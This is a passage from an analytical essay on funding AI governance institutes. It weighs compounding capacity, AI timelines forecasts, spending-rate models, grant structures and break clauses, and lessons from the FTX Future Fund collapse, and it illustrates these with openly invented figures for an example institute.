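| 15% (lasts) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% (compounds) | 20 | 42 | 66 | 93 | 122 | 197 |

While the money lasts, capacity rises every year in all three rows, so a donor could easily mistake the fading case for compounding. The yearly gains are a better guide because, with steady funding, they shrink in the fading case (17, 14, 12, 10) and grow in the compounding case (22, 24, 27, 29).

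By this test, the invented readiness figures for general support (1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 points) don't compound. The yearly gains are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so readiness grows quickly and then levels off. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) suggests treating growth that soon reaches a plateau as a lasting improvement. His example is an organisation that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000, which is a large gain but only a step up to a new level.

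### Where growth comes from

Training is the clearest way for capacity to compound. Suppose the institute's five senior staff train four fellows a year, and one fellow in four later trains others. That adds one trainer a year to the existing five, so g is 20%. In the invented monitoring figures, three departures over five years equal 12% of the senior team a year, which leaves net growth of 8%. If only one fellow in ten became a trainer, g would be 8% and training capacity would shrink by 4% a year. To keep capacity steady, 15% of fellows would have to become trainers. Programmes often publish how many fellows they have placed in jobs, but a donor interested in compounding should ask how many have since taught or supervised somebody.

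Some communities have grown very fast. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Ord recalls founding Giving What We Can with William MacAskill in 2009. More than 10,000 people have since joined, promising part of their income to charity. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. But these are successes Ord knows personally, and the release of ChatGPT would have drawn people into AI governance anyway.

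Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, or a doubling every three to seven years. That rate reflects recruitment, departures and new donors' money, so it is probably higher than the community's existing capacity alone would have produced.

Reputation can also attract money, and about three quarters of BUILD grantees said Ford's grant had helped them raise more. This helps the grantee grow, but the field as a whole may have no more money than before if the new donor would otherwise have funded a similar group.

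Influence may help an institution gain more influence, because people trust it and invite it to meetings that others can't attend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that doubling existing influence makes each dollar spent on gaining more of it 1.23 times as productive, with a 90% range of about 0.6 to 2. The low end is possible because the best opportunities may run out, and because people may become suspicious of a group gathering power, as Horizon's critics did. Influence grows in proportion to itself, as the simple model assumes, only at the top of the range. On the paper's central guess, influence would level off under steady spending.

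### Where decay comes from

In the year before the invented grant, two of the institute's five senior staff left. At that rate, 40% a year, half of a senior team would be gone in about 16 months. At the 12% a year that followed, it would take nearly five and a half years. Reducing departures from 40% to 12% adds 28 percentage points to net growth, compared with 20 from training in the hopeful case, so a director who can keep good people may add more capacity than one who starts a fellowship.

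Departures do less harm when someone else can take over, as at CSET when its founding director left for the White House after two years. They do the most harm when an institution runs out of money, as at the Center for AI Policy, which lost most of its staff at once and, with them, most of its relationships in Congress.

Access to decision-makers seems to fade faster than knowledge does. Cook and Corlouer assume that influence over AI developers halves every 2.8 years, with a 90% range of under three months to nearly five years, because those developers may fall behind and new ones enter the field. For research, they assume a loss of 3% a year, or a half-life of about 23 years. These numbers are guesses by Tristan Cook, who says he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer than that.

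Some knowledge ages much faster than that. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if human-level AI came in 2050, which implies a loss of roughly 4–15% a year. Papers about one model or one company probably age this quickly, while knowledge of how a committee writes a bill should last longer.

A change of government can end access overnight. It can also create access, as the 2021 change of president did for several people from CSET. Ord's essay for Forethought breaks down a forecast by presidential term. The forecast is by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting advanced AI soon. In early 2026, it gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, and a 24% chance that this would take more than three terms. Trust from both parties protects access at elections,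 so it lowers d even if it doesn't raise g.

### Why compounding is hard to measure

A rising budget does not by itself show that an institute's returns compound, because budgets also rise when donors give more to the whole field. Manifund estimates that the AI safety funders it tracks will give about 3.3 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If the example institute doubled its budget from $3 million to $6 million over that year, it would still fall short of the roughly $9.8 million it needed to maintain its share of the field's money.

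Some of a larger budget also goes on higher prices. When AI companies and other institutes bid for the same researchers, the director may have to raise salaries by 30% to keep the same twelve people. The number of experienced staff is therefore a better measure than dollars, but it can rise without the field growing, as when an institute recruits an expert from a neighbouring think tank.

Survivorship bias can also make growth look faster than it is. Suppose ten institutes start with equal capacity, and over five years five close and the other five double their capacity. A study of only the survivors would show growth of 15% a year, but the total capacity of the original ten would be unchanged. A donor can reduce this error by following every organisation that received a grant in a given year, including those that have closed.

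Selection bias is another problem, since donors tend to give more to institutes that are already doing well. A large grant also hides an institute's decline until the grant ends, so the years afterward are the most useful to measure. The Think Tank Initiative's figures end too early to cover those years, but they show little sign of compounding, since most of its institutes finished with the same financial risk rating they started with.

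A donor would therefore be wise to treat the example institute's gains as lasting, with some decay, until there is evidence that former fellows are training others or that capacity grows in years of flat funding.

### Weighting each year

The horizon is the number of years over which a donor counts the results of a grant. The donor can weight each year by the chance that the institute's work still matters, instead of choosing a fixed number of years. The work might stop mattering because transformative AI has taken the decisions away from officials, or because an international treaty has settled the issues the institute works on. If the chance of this happening in any year is h, and w is 1 − h, the first year counts in full, the second counts for w, the third for w², and so on.

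The weighted totals for the two ways of funding the example institute are

project grants: 2 + 2w + 2w² + 2w³ + 2w⁴

general support: 1 + 2w + 4w² + 6w³ + 7w⁴

Subtracting the first from the second gives general support's lead:

−1 + 2w² + 4w³ + 5w⁴

This is zero when w is about 0.454, so general support has the higher total until the yearly chance of closing reaches about 55%. The table shows both totals at that point.

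| Year | Chance that the work still matters | Project grants: readiness | Weighted | General support: readiness | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 45% | 2 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 9% | 2 | 0.18 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4% | 2 | 0.08 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Total | | | 3.6 | | 3.5 |

The apparent safety of a 55% break-even depends on strong growth in readiness. If readiness under general support went 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the lead would be −1 + w² + w³ + 2w⁴, which is zero when w is about 0.64, so the break-even would fall to a 36% chance of closing each year. It would fall to about 28% if the donor kept the original figures but allowed a one in two chance that the institute stays at 1 point.

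Weighting also helps a donor decide how much to count the years after the grant. Suppose other donors keep the institute running from year 6, and its readiness of 7 points declines with a half-life of 2.8 years, as Cook and Corlouer assume for influence. Without weighting, years 6 to 10 would add 17.6 points to the original 20. Weighted for a 20% yearly chance of closing, the first five years are worth 11.1 points and the next five add only 4.3. The new donors also deserve part of the credit for those 4.3 points, so a donor who stopped counting at year 5 would not be far wrong.

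### What current forecasts imply

Forecasts of advanced AI differ too much to settle how long donors should count returns, but they do show which donors should worry about the horizon. In an essay for Forethought, Ord gives a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, a median date of 2038, and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date.

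*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, reports a more distant forecast from the LEAP panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. The panel's median was 2050 for AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, is at the other extreme. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human team working without AI.

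The table turns these forecasts into a constant yearly chance that the horizon closes and applies it to the invented readiness figures. The forecasts are for different events, and the horizon might not close when any of them happens.

| Forecast | Yearly chance of closing | Project grants | General support | General support, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel: median 2050 | 3% | 9.4 | 18.5 | 12.1 |
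| Ord: one in five within five years | 4% | 9.2 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Kokotajlo in early 2026: median 2030 | 16% | 7.3 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| An even chance each year from 2027 | 50% | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

General support is clearly better in the first two rows. In the third, it is still better, but only slightly if growth is slow. The last row is close to the AI Futures Project's current view, and there the choice depends on details a donor can't know in advance.

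It is hard to say which row to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most. That is a reason to doubt the 2050 median. But the forecasts of early dates have been unstable. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Kokotajlo's group judged in February that progress was about two thirds as fast as it had expected, and moved its date for human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032. Nine months later, its forecast for a superhuman researcher was 2027 again. Forecasters will probably make several such revisions during a five-year grant.

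Even a donor who accepts the 2027 forecast needn't rule out general support. In the invented figures, general support is 1 point behind in the first year, level in the second and a total of 11 points ahead over the next three. If the horizon either ends by the close of year 2 or lasts through year 5, general support is the better choice when the chance of it lasting is above about 9%. With the slower growth figures, that chance would have to be above 25%.

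The institute might also still have plenty to do after transformative AI arrives. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that donors shouldn't treat human-level AI as a deadline. They expect much of the best giving to happen during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If the institute's work kept a tenth of its value after the horizon closed, general support would come out ahead in the invented example, whatever the yearly chance of closing. But the work might keep none of its value if governments had lost control by then.

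### Ord on early and late work

Ord's 2014 essay explains why the kind of work matters as well as its timing. People are "nearsighted" about the future, he argued, so specific research on a distant threat can easily address the wrong problem or repeat what others would have done anyway. He thought it could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

Other work is better done early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, and so does improving an organisation, since it can use the improvement for longer. An early hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some projects have stages that must be done in sequence, though Ord was unsure how many years of head start they need. Difficulty foreseeing a threat is less of a problem for flexible resources such as political influence, because their owners can redirect them once the threat is clearer.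 This favours general support over an early project grant for a particular rule.

Ord assumed in 2014 that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years away, after a survey of experts gave medians of 2040 and 2050. His own median is now 12 years away, so there is less time for growth to produce results and less reason to postpone specific work. In his newer essay for Forethought, he still argues for slow projects. A book takes about five years to have real influence, and with a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, it keeps 80% of its expected value. The example institute would keep more, 88% on the same forecast, because it does some useful work from the first year.

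However, Ord thinks AI governance is more neglected now than it will be later, which gives direct work today an extra advantage, sometimes a bigger one than the risk of being too late gives it. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for these effects.

### Trammell's case for patience

A donor could also invest the money and give it later. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, sets out the case for this in the podcast interview *How becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). The American stock market has returned over 7% a year for a century. At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred. Later donors will also know more, and now is unlikely to be the time when money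 can do the most good.

Trammell's argument assumes that a fund can survive for a very long time and keep to its purpose. He discusses the waqfs, Islamic charitable trusts that came to own a large share of the Ottoman economy. Many lasted for centuries but eventually lost their property to states or war.

Trammell doubts that a gift's benefits often compound faster than invested money for long. If the benefits of a school built centuries ago had done so, they would now dominate its region's economy. The example institute's benefits would outpace a 7% market return only while training kept them growing at a net 8% a year, and a field with a few hundred jobs will run out of places for new trainers fairly soon.

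However, Trammell agrees that a donor who expects transformative AI within about a decade has a brief and very important chance to spend, because AI might cause a disaster or make everyone so rich that later gifts hardly matter. AI might also make saved money more useful. If transformative AI is further away, he thinks it is unclear whether to spend or save.

With the invented figures, much depends on the date. If the donor starts the same grant a year later, every result also comes a year later and is worth 1 − h times as much, where h is the yearly chance of closing. To make up for this, the money must grow by h ÷ (1 − h) in that year, assuming that a bigger grant buys proportionately more readiness. If h is 20%, the money needs a 25% return. If h is Ord's 4%, it needs less than 5%, and an ordinary index fund might earn that. Ord's forecast alone would therefore not be a reason for the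 donor to hurry.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Cook and Guillaume Corlouer tried to work out how fast donors should spend. In their model, a single funder holds all the money for AI safety and each year divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. What it doesn't spend earns interest. On their central guesses, influence changes each year by

c × x^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

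where x is spending on influence, I is existing influence and c represents competition. They set c at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and expect it to fall eventually to 0.02, which would make influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015. The exponent on spending means that extra money helps only a little. Five times the spending in a year brings only 1.4 times as much new influence, so a funder can't make up for lost years by spending everything at the end.

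In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, hardly changing while preparation is poor and then rising steeply. The model weights each year by the probability that human-level AI arrives then, and a computer searches for the spending plan with the best overall chance of a good outcome.

Cook and Corlouer found that with a median arrival date of 2030 for advanced AI, the best plan spent between 25% and 35% of the money each year in the 2020s. With a median of 2050, it spent 15% or less each year. They thought donors were spending at most 3% at the time. The best plan's gain over spending a steady 4% ranged from 39% to under 2%, so a donor with distant timelines loses little by getting the rate wrong.

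Other models give lower rates. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* uses a standard result from economics for the share of a fund to spend each year:

share = (rη − r + δ) ÷ η

Here r is the return on investment, δ is the discount rate, which includes the chance of the horizon closing, and η measures how quickly extra spending loses value. When η is 1, the share to spend each year is δ. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* therefore implies that a donor with $10 million and a 20% discount rate should spend $2 million in the first year, and one with a 4% rate should spend $400,000. Under the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5%, even if human-level AI comes early.

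Cook and Corlouer's higher rates depend on about 40 inputs. They think their model's biggest weakness is that it mostly leaves out research by people its funders don't support. The model also assumes that nobody can delay human-level AI, though AI governance institutions might help delay it. And it lets funders spend heavily after a late warning, a step that Cook later called "subtly problematic" after Trammell had examined it.

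The money they counted was also much less secure than it looked. Of the $32.3 billion they attributed to the effective altruism community, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after they published. Their results suggest that funders with a tenth of the money should save more at first, so the collapse affected how quickly funders should spend as well as how much they had.

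### New donors and the time institutions need

People who own shares in AI companies may soon donate much more money. This changes the value of waiting, since a donor's later grants would have to compete with theirs. MacAskill and Davidson think an investor who expects transformative AI could plausibly make 10 to 100 times their money, which would easily beat the returns calculated above. But Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* points out that the new donors hold the same kinds of shares.

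In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year expected from other donors will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. The example assumes that impact depends only on a donor's share of the funding. That is too simple, because a good project is still worth funding when other donors are rich. The example also assumes that the new donors will give.

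The two sides differ mostly over how much to spend soon. Manifund reports that MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30–50% instead, though it runs a grantmaking platform and would gain from faster giving. But MacAskill also thinks the best spending is often the kind that prepares donors to give well later, and building institutions seems to qualify. He and Davidson consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, and $10 million is small next to the sums they have in mind.

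Coefficient Giving values money now more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. If the hypothetical grant started two years late, readiness over the first five years would be 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4, a total of 7 points instead of 20. The other 13 points would arrive in years 6 and 7, and would count only if the donor's horizon extended that far. New donors make an early start more valuable because they will need capable institutions to fund, but they also make it more likely that someone else would have paid for the institute.

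Coefficient Giving hedges across possible arrival dates for transformative AI. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team there to work out what to do if it arrives within a few years. Coefficient's other AI teams specialise by subject and plan for a range of dates, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of their work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer. Coefficient therefore doesn't have to choose one row of the forecast table, but it accepts that some grants will mature too late and that others will pay for work that turns out not to have been urgent.

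A donor with a single $10 million grant can't spread the risk in the same way, but can consider what other donors already cover. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk are putting too little into projects that need five years or more. Forethought similarly advises donors who want to prevent an AI takeover to plan mainly for dates closer to 2035, because a fast transition would leave too little time to hire people with their money. It advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to concentrate on earlier dates. The example institute would have to plan for both periods, since its staff have to answer officials' questions this year while training the people who will answer them in 2035.

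## Setting the length, conditions and end of a grant

A donor who has chosen a five-year grant for the example institute still has to decide how firmly to promise the money. If the donor can't withdraw the promise, the director can hire people for the whole period, but the donor has to keep funding the institute even if it turns out badly. As before, all figures for the institute are invented.

### The main forms of grant

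| Form | Hiring | Candour | Donor's ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year project grants | Short contracts tied to the project | The director has a proposal to sell every year | High |
| General support renewed each year | Free choice of staff, but no promises beyond a year | Bad news may cost the next renewal | High |
| General support for three to five years | Contracts of several years | Better, at least until the last year | Low without a break clause |
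| Payments tied to milestones | Staff work on whatever triggers payment | Pressure to declare milestones complete | High if the institute misses one |
| Tapering support | Fast early hiring, then cuts or fundraising | Pressure to look self-sufficient | Low, but the sums shrink |
| Gift to reserves | Protects existing jobs | A bad year is easier to admit | None after payment |
| Endowment | A few permanent posts | Staff can disagree with the donor freely | None after payment |

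The claim that longer grants make grantees more candid rests mostly on funders' own observations. Kathy Reich, who ran BUILD, explains in *Ford Extends Its Experiment in Flexible Funding by $1 Billion* that a five-year commitment means not every conversation with a grantee has to be about renewal. She found that grantees could be "more honest about what's not working". But a funder can't easily know what grantees still leave out, and Reich doubted that the imbalance of power ever fully disappears.

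Long-term general support also saves grantees time. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Ford Foundation's BUILD Program Reports Strong Initial Outcomes* describes two organisations that no longer had to reapply to Ford each year. One of them, the immigrant rights network United We Dream, had flexible money when demand for its help jumped after Donald Trump's first inauguration, whereas a project grant written a year earlier would probably have been for other work.

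Milestone payments suit work that an institute can finish by itself, such as a database of AI incidents, but not lobbying, because the legislature decides when a bill moves. They also require the institute to fund the work before it is paid. If the donor paid $1 million after every six months of work, the example institute would have to cover the first $1 million itself, and it has only $500,000 in free reserves.

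Donors taper grants for a sensible reason, to stop a grantee from relying on one funder forever. The Jim Joseph Foundation, an American funder of Jewish education, tried this with grants for expansion. Its *JJF Build Grant Strategy Challenges* (2023) reports that the shrinking payments frustrated some grantees, and that hiring and finding other lasting income took longer than they expected. Suppose the donor paid the example institute $3 million in the first year, then $2.5 million, $2 million, $1.5 million and $1 million. The institute would get the most money before it had the people to spend it well, and the least in year 5, when officials most wanted its help.

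A gift of $500,000, a twentieth of the donor's $10 million, would raise the institute's reserves from two months of expenses to four. An endowment would require far more money. If the institute spent 4% of it a year, the whole $10 million would provide $400,000 annually, enough to pay fewer than two staff. Keeping all eight would take a $50 million endowment. For a donor who expects transformative AI within ten years, an endowment would also leave most of the money unspent until after that AI arrived.

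Donors can combine these forms. At the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, seed money from two foundations covers baseline costs for the first five years, according to CFG's *Our funding*. Other donors add grants for particular programmes, and the core staff still have jobs if one of those grants ends.

### What a break clause saves

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the example institute proves weak after two years. By then the donor has paid $4 million and still owes $6 million, so the expected sum at risk under an unconditional grant is 30% of $6 million, or $1.8 million. A break clause lets the donor end the grant early after a review. If the clause requires a year's notice, the donor pays a weak institute only $2 million more, and the expected sum at risk falls to $0.6 million.

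| Terms | Still to pay if the institute proves weak | Expected sum at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, unconditional | $6M | $1.8M |
| Break clause, one year's notice | $2M | $0.6M |
| Break clause, six months' notice | $1M | $0.3M |
| Annual renewal, no notice | $0 | $0 |

The 30% may be too low. If the donor used the Think Tank Initiative's rate and gave the institute only an even chance, the first two figures would be $3 million and $1 million. But the donor wouldn't lose all of the money at risk, because even a weak institute does some useful work.

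Annual renewal looks best in the table because the table leaves out the staff and plans that the institute loses when its funding is always in doubt. In the earlier estimate, $10 million of general support bought 20 points of readiness over five years, or one point for $500,000. The $0.6 million that annual renewal saves, compared with the break clause, could therefore buy 1.2 points elsewhere. The doubt matters mostly if the institute is good, and there is a 70% chance that it is. Annual renewal is therefore worth it only if it lowers a good institute's readiness by less than about 1.7 points (1.2 ÷ 0.7). A one-year delay in hiring lowered readiness by six points, so a delay of three or four months, while good candidates turned down jobs that might last only a year, would be enough to cancel the saving.

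The same calculation favours the break clause over the unconditional grant. The clause saves $1.2 million, enough to justify losing up to 3.4 points at a good institute, and I doubt it would do that much harm if the donor could use it only once. Staff would know at the start that they had three years of money, and after a good review that they had the full five. If the donor could give notice at any time, staff could never be sure of more than the next twelve months.

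All this assumes that the review is always correct. If it instead catches 80% of weak institutes and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, the expected sum at risk rises from $0.6 million to $0.84 million. There is also a 7% chance that the donor drops a good institute just before years 4 and 5, which provide 13 of its 20 points.

### Writing a review that isn't a quota

A grant review is easiest to write as a list of outputs to count, such as twelve reports and forty briefings by the end of the second year. But once $4 million in funding depends on meeting those targets, the staff will write twelve reports even if nobody needs them.

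It is better to test what the institute can do than to count its papers. In the first month, the donor and the director could agree on an outside reviewer, who gets five days in month 21. The reviewer grades three papers chosen at random, phones five officials from the institute's log of enquiries and runs one procedures drill. These checks are meant to show whether the institute can do useful work that it couldn't do at the start. An institute with fewer than three papers to sample after 21 months would still need to explain why.

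The reviewer should give most weight to measures that change early. In the invented monitoring figures, the institute was answering officials much faster by year 2, but the marks for its papers had barely changed. A donor who insisted on clearly better papers by then would have dropped an institute that went on to improve. Mistakes are better discussed frankly on a separate occasion, ideally with someone who has no vote on the money.

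The agreement should also set out in advance what evidence leads to which decision. For the example institute, the terms might be these.

| Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Continue | The director has filled the main posts, and most early signs are better than at the start |
| Add money | Staff are turning down good requests, someone is ready to manage more people, and another donor will share the later cost |
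| Review again in six months | Results are mixed, for a reason that has passed, such as one late hire |
| End with a year's notice | Senior staff have left and nobody can replace them, the institute won't correct serious errors, or its policies now look likely to do harm |
| Stop at once | Fraud or illegal spending |

The absence of a new law is not on the list because it may not reflect the institute's work. If a policy opening has a 20% chance of coming each year, there is a 64% chance that none comes before the review, however good the institute is. Increasing a grant requires stronger evidence than continuing it, because a larger staff is harder to pay for when the grant ends.

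Some donors will want to be able to end a grant for reasons unrelated to the work, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did when it withdrew a grant over the recipient's public statements. The agreement should state these reasons, because staff who have to guess what would offend a donor may avoid saying things the donor wouldn't mind.

### Giving notice

If the donor left without warning, the example institute would be short about $167,000 a month, and its $500,000 of free reserves would last three months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone took five months to decide on this year's applications. A year's notice gives the director time for a round of fundraising, and each month of notice costs the donor only $50,000 in expectation (30% of a month's payment). Notice also lets staff leave one at a time and hand over their contacts, which the Center for AI Policy's staff had little chance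 to do.

Grantees also need notice about renewal. Some BUILD grantees began cutting back in the third year of their five-year grants because they couldn't count on more money. The donor to the example institute could promise to decide by the end of year 4 whether to make a second grant. Even a refusal then would help the director more than encouraging hints that lasted until the final month.

A funder can close in an orderly way. EA Funds, a grantmaking body within effective altruism, closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 with about $3.7 million left. Manifund reports that roughly $2.8 million is going mostly to people who had already applied, and the rest to a successor fund.

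Donors can also announce how long they expect to give. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to reduce risks from advanced AI (GTR Foundation, *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million*, 2026). Spread evenly, that is €16.7 million a year over three years or €7.1 million a year over seven. The range lets Beckers spend faster if AI advances quickly, and applicants can see from it that the money could run out as early as 2029. They can't tell from it how long their own grants will last, because the foundation's support runs from first funding for research or computing to several years of help in building an organisation. A director can safely offer a three-year job only after securing a three-year grant.

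### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A long commitment also depends on the donor's finances. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022, planning to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. FTX collapsed in November and the fund's team resigned. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

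Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* reports, citing one unnamed source, that about $90 million of the promised money would never arrive. That is 56% of the September total, or a somewhat smaller share if the fund made more awards in the autumn. The fund's website listed roughly 200 recipients.

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, was due to receive a $5 million grant in three instalments from a separate Bankman-Fried foundation. The first instalment came in February 2022, and the foundation put the other two on hold. ProPublica's managers told staff that they would carry on with other money. The example institute would get two thirds of its budget from one donor, so it probably couldn't do the same if that donor stopped paying.

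Grantees could lose even money they had already received, because FTX's bankruptcy estate could try to reclaim it. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, held off spending $350,000 it had received in August. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that its British and American charities paid the estate $26,786,503, all that they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures also announced that it would turn the projects it housed into independent organisations. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on extreme risks, returned its FTX money too.

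Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had turned down $7.5 million of FTX money after due diligence, and the research organisation MITRE had turned down $485,000. Neither would tell Bloomberg why. It is hard to blame the organisations that accepted, since investors with far more resources had examined FTX and missed the fraud. One recipient, Lightcone, did limit its exposure. Someone there wrote in the discussion under the resignation letter that they had been willing to take a grant despite doubting Bankman-Fried's honesty, but had encouraged Lightcone to get a property loan from a different funder because a long relationship with FTX seemed much riskier.

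Other donors couldn't simply fill the gap, because some of them also had less money. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Holden Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the year, partly because Meta's share price fell, and that it would now have more applicants to choose from. Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants and paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and effective altruism, expecting the pause to last about a month. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people who had lost Future Fund grants to apply, but did not guarantee funding. Open Philanthropy records that the eventual help included $753,162 for individuals who had to change their career plans.

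Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments, so an institute halfway through one of its five-year grants was protected from the higher standard. But an equally good institute due for annual renewal had to compete with the Future Fund's former grantees.

### Depending on one donor

Solvent donors also change their minds. Open Philanthropy once announced that Good Ventures, its main funder, had become open to research on the moral status of digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. This helped some applicants, but a donor can also stop funding a category for reasons unrelated to the quality of a grantee's work. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. According to Manifund, the money doesn't seem to have materialised, and the figure is no longer on the foundation's website.

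A donor can push a grantee to find other support by making a gift conditional on it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons if other funders gave another $10 million. That can work well for a fund that many donors are already considering. It could backfire for the example institute, which would lose the conditional gift as well if other donors did not give. Paying for a fundraiser out of general support is slower but carries less risk.

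It also matters whose fortune is behind each grant, since one person's money can reach institutes through several funders, as Moskovitz's does. One test is how long the institute could keep its staff if its largest source of wealth disappeared. In the invented figures for year 4, free reserves had grown to $1 million, enough to replace the main donor's funding for six months.

### Money from AI fortunes

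Much of the new money will come from people who own shares in AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if those shares fall, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink just as the case for checking them grows. The case might not grow if the shares fell because AI proved less powerful than investors had hoped. But a serious accident could create a policy opening and make the donors poorer in the same week, and an institute without reserves would then have to lay off staff when it was most useful.

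The more common worry is about influence. As Manifund describes it, the Astralis Foundation's ban on money from major AI companies and their employees doesn't mention outside investors in those companies, who may have just as much to lose from regulation. But no single donor dominates the foundation's pool of funds.

Coefficient donates its AI shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to the charity's page, which Manifund cites, Coefficient's forecast for these donations is hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Coefficient also makes its grant investigators list relatives, close friends, former employers and other ties that could bias them, and update the list at least once a year. These rules cover Coefficient's own investments and staff, but not donors who hold AI shares and give through it, and Coefficient is looking for new donors. Alexander Berger told Smith that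 Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives.

Some funders openly take company money. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) describes Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI whose first backers included the French government, Google, Salesforce and part of the Omidyar Network. Omidyar is also a founding partner of Humanity AI, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) presents as an attempt to reduce developers' control over the technology. The two efforts don't necessarily conflict. Google can help pay for public AI projects with little harm to its business, but it would have more reason to object if Current AI started campaigning for rules that restricted Google.

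Grantees can criticise a major funder and keep its support. In the same discussion of the Future Fund's collapse, someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that the institute had often criticised Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder, without seeming to hurt its chances of more funding. A well-known organisation can probably risk this more easily than a new one.

Suppose a founder of an AI company offered to be the example institute's $2 million donor. The director could refuse and do without eight people, or accept on terms that limit the founder's influence. The founder would see no drafts and have no say in hiring. The institute would sell any donated shares at once and publish the size and dates of the gift. CFG goes further and tells readers that its seed funder has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties. The year's notice would also help, provided the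 founder couldn't cut it short because of something the institute published, since staff who wrote a report that damaged the founder's company would still have twelve months of salaries after the founder read it.
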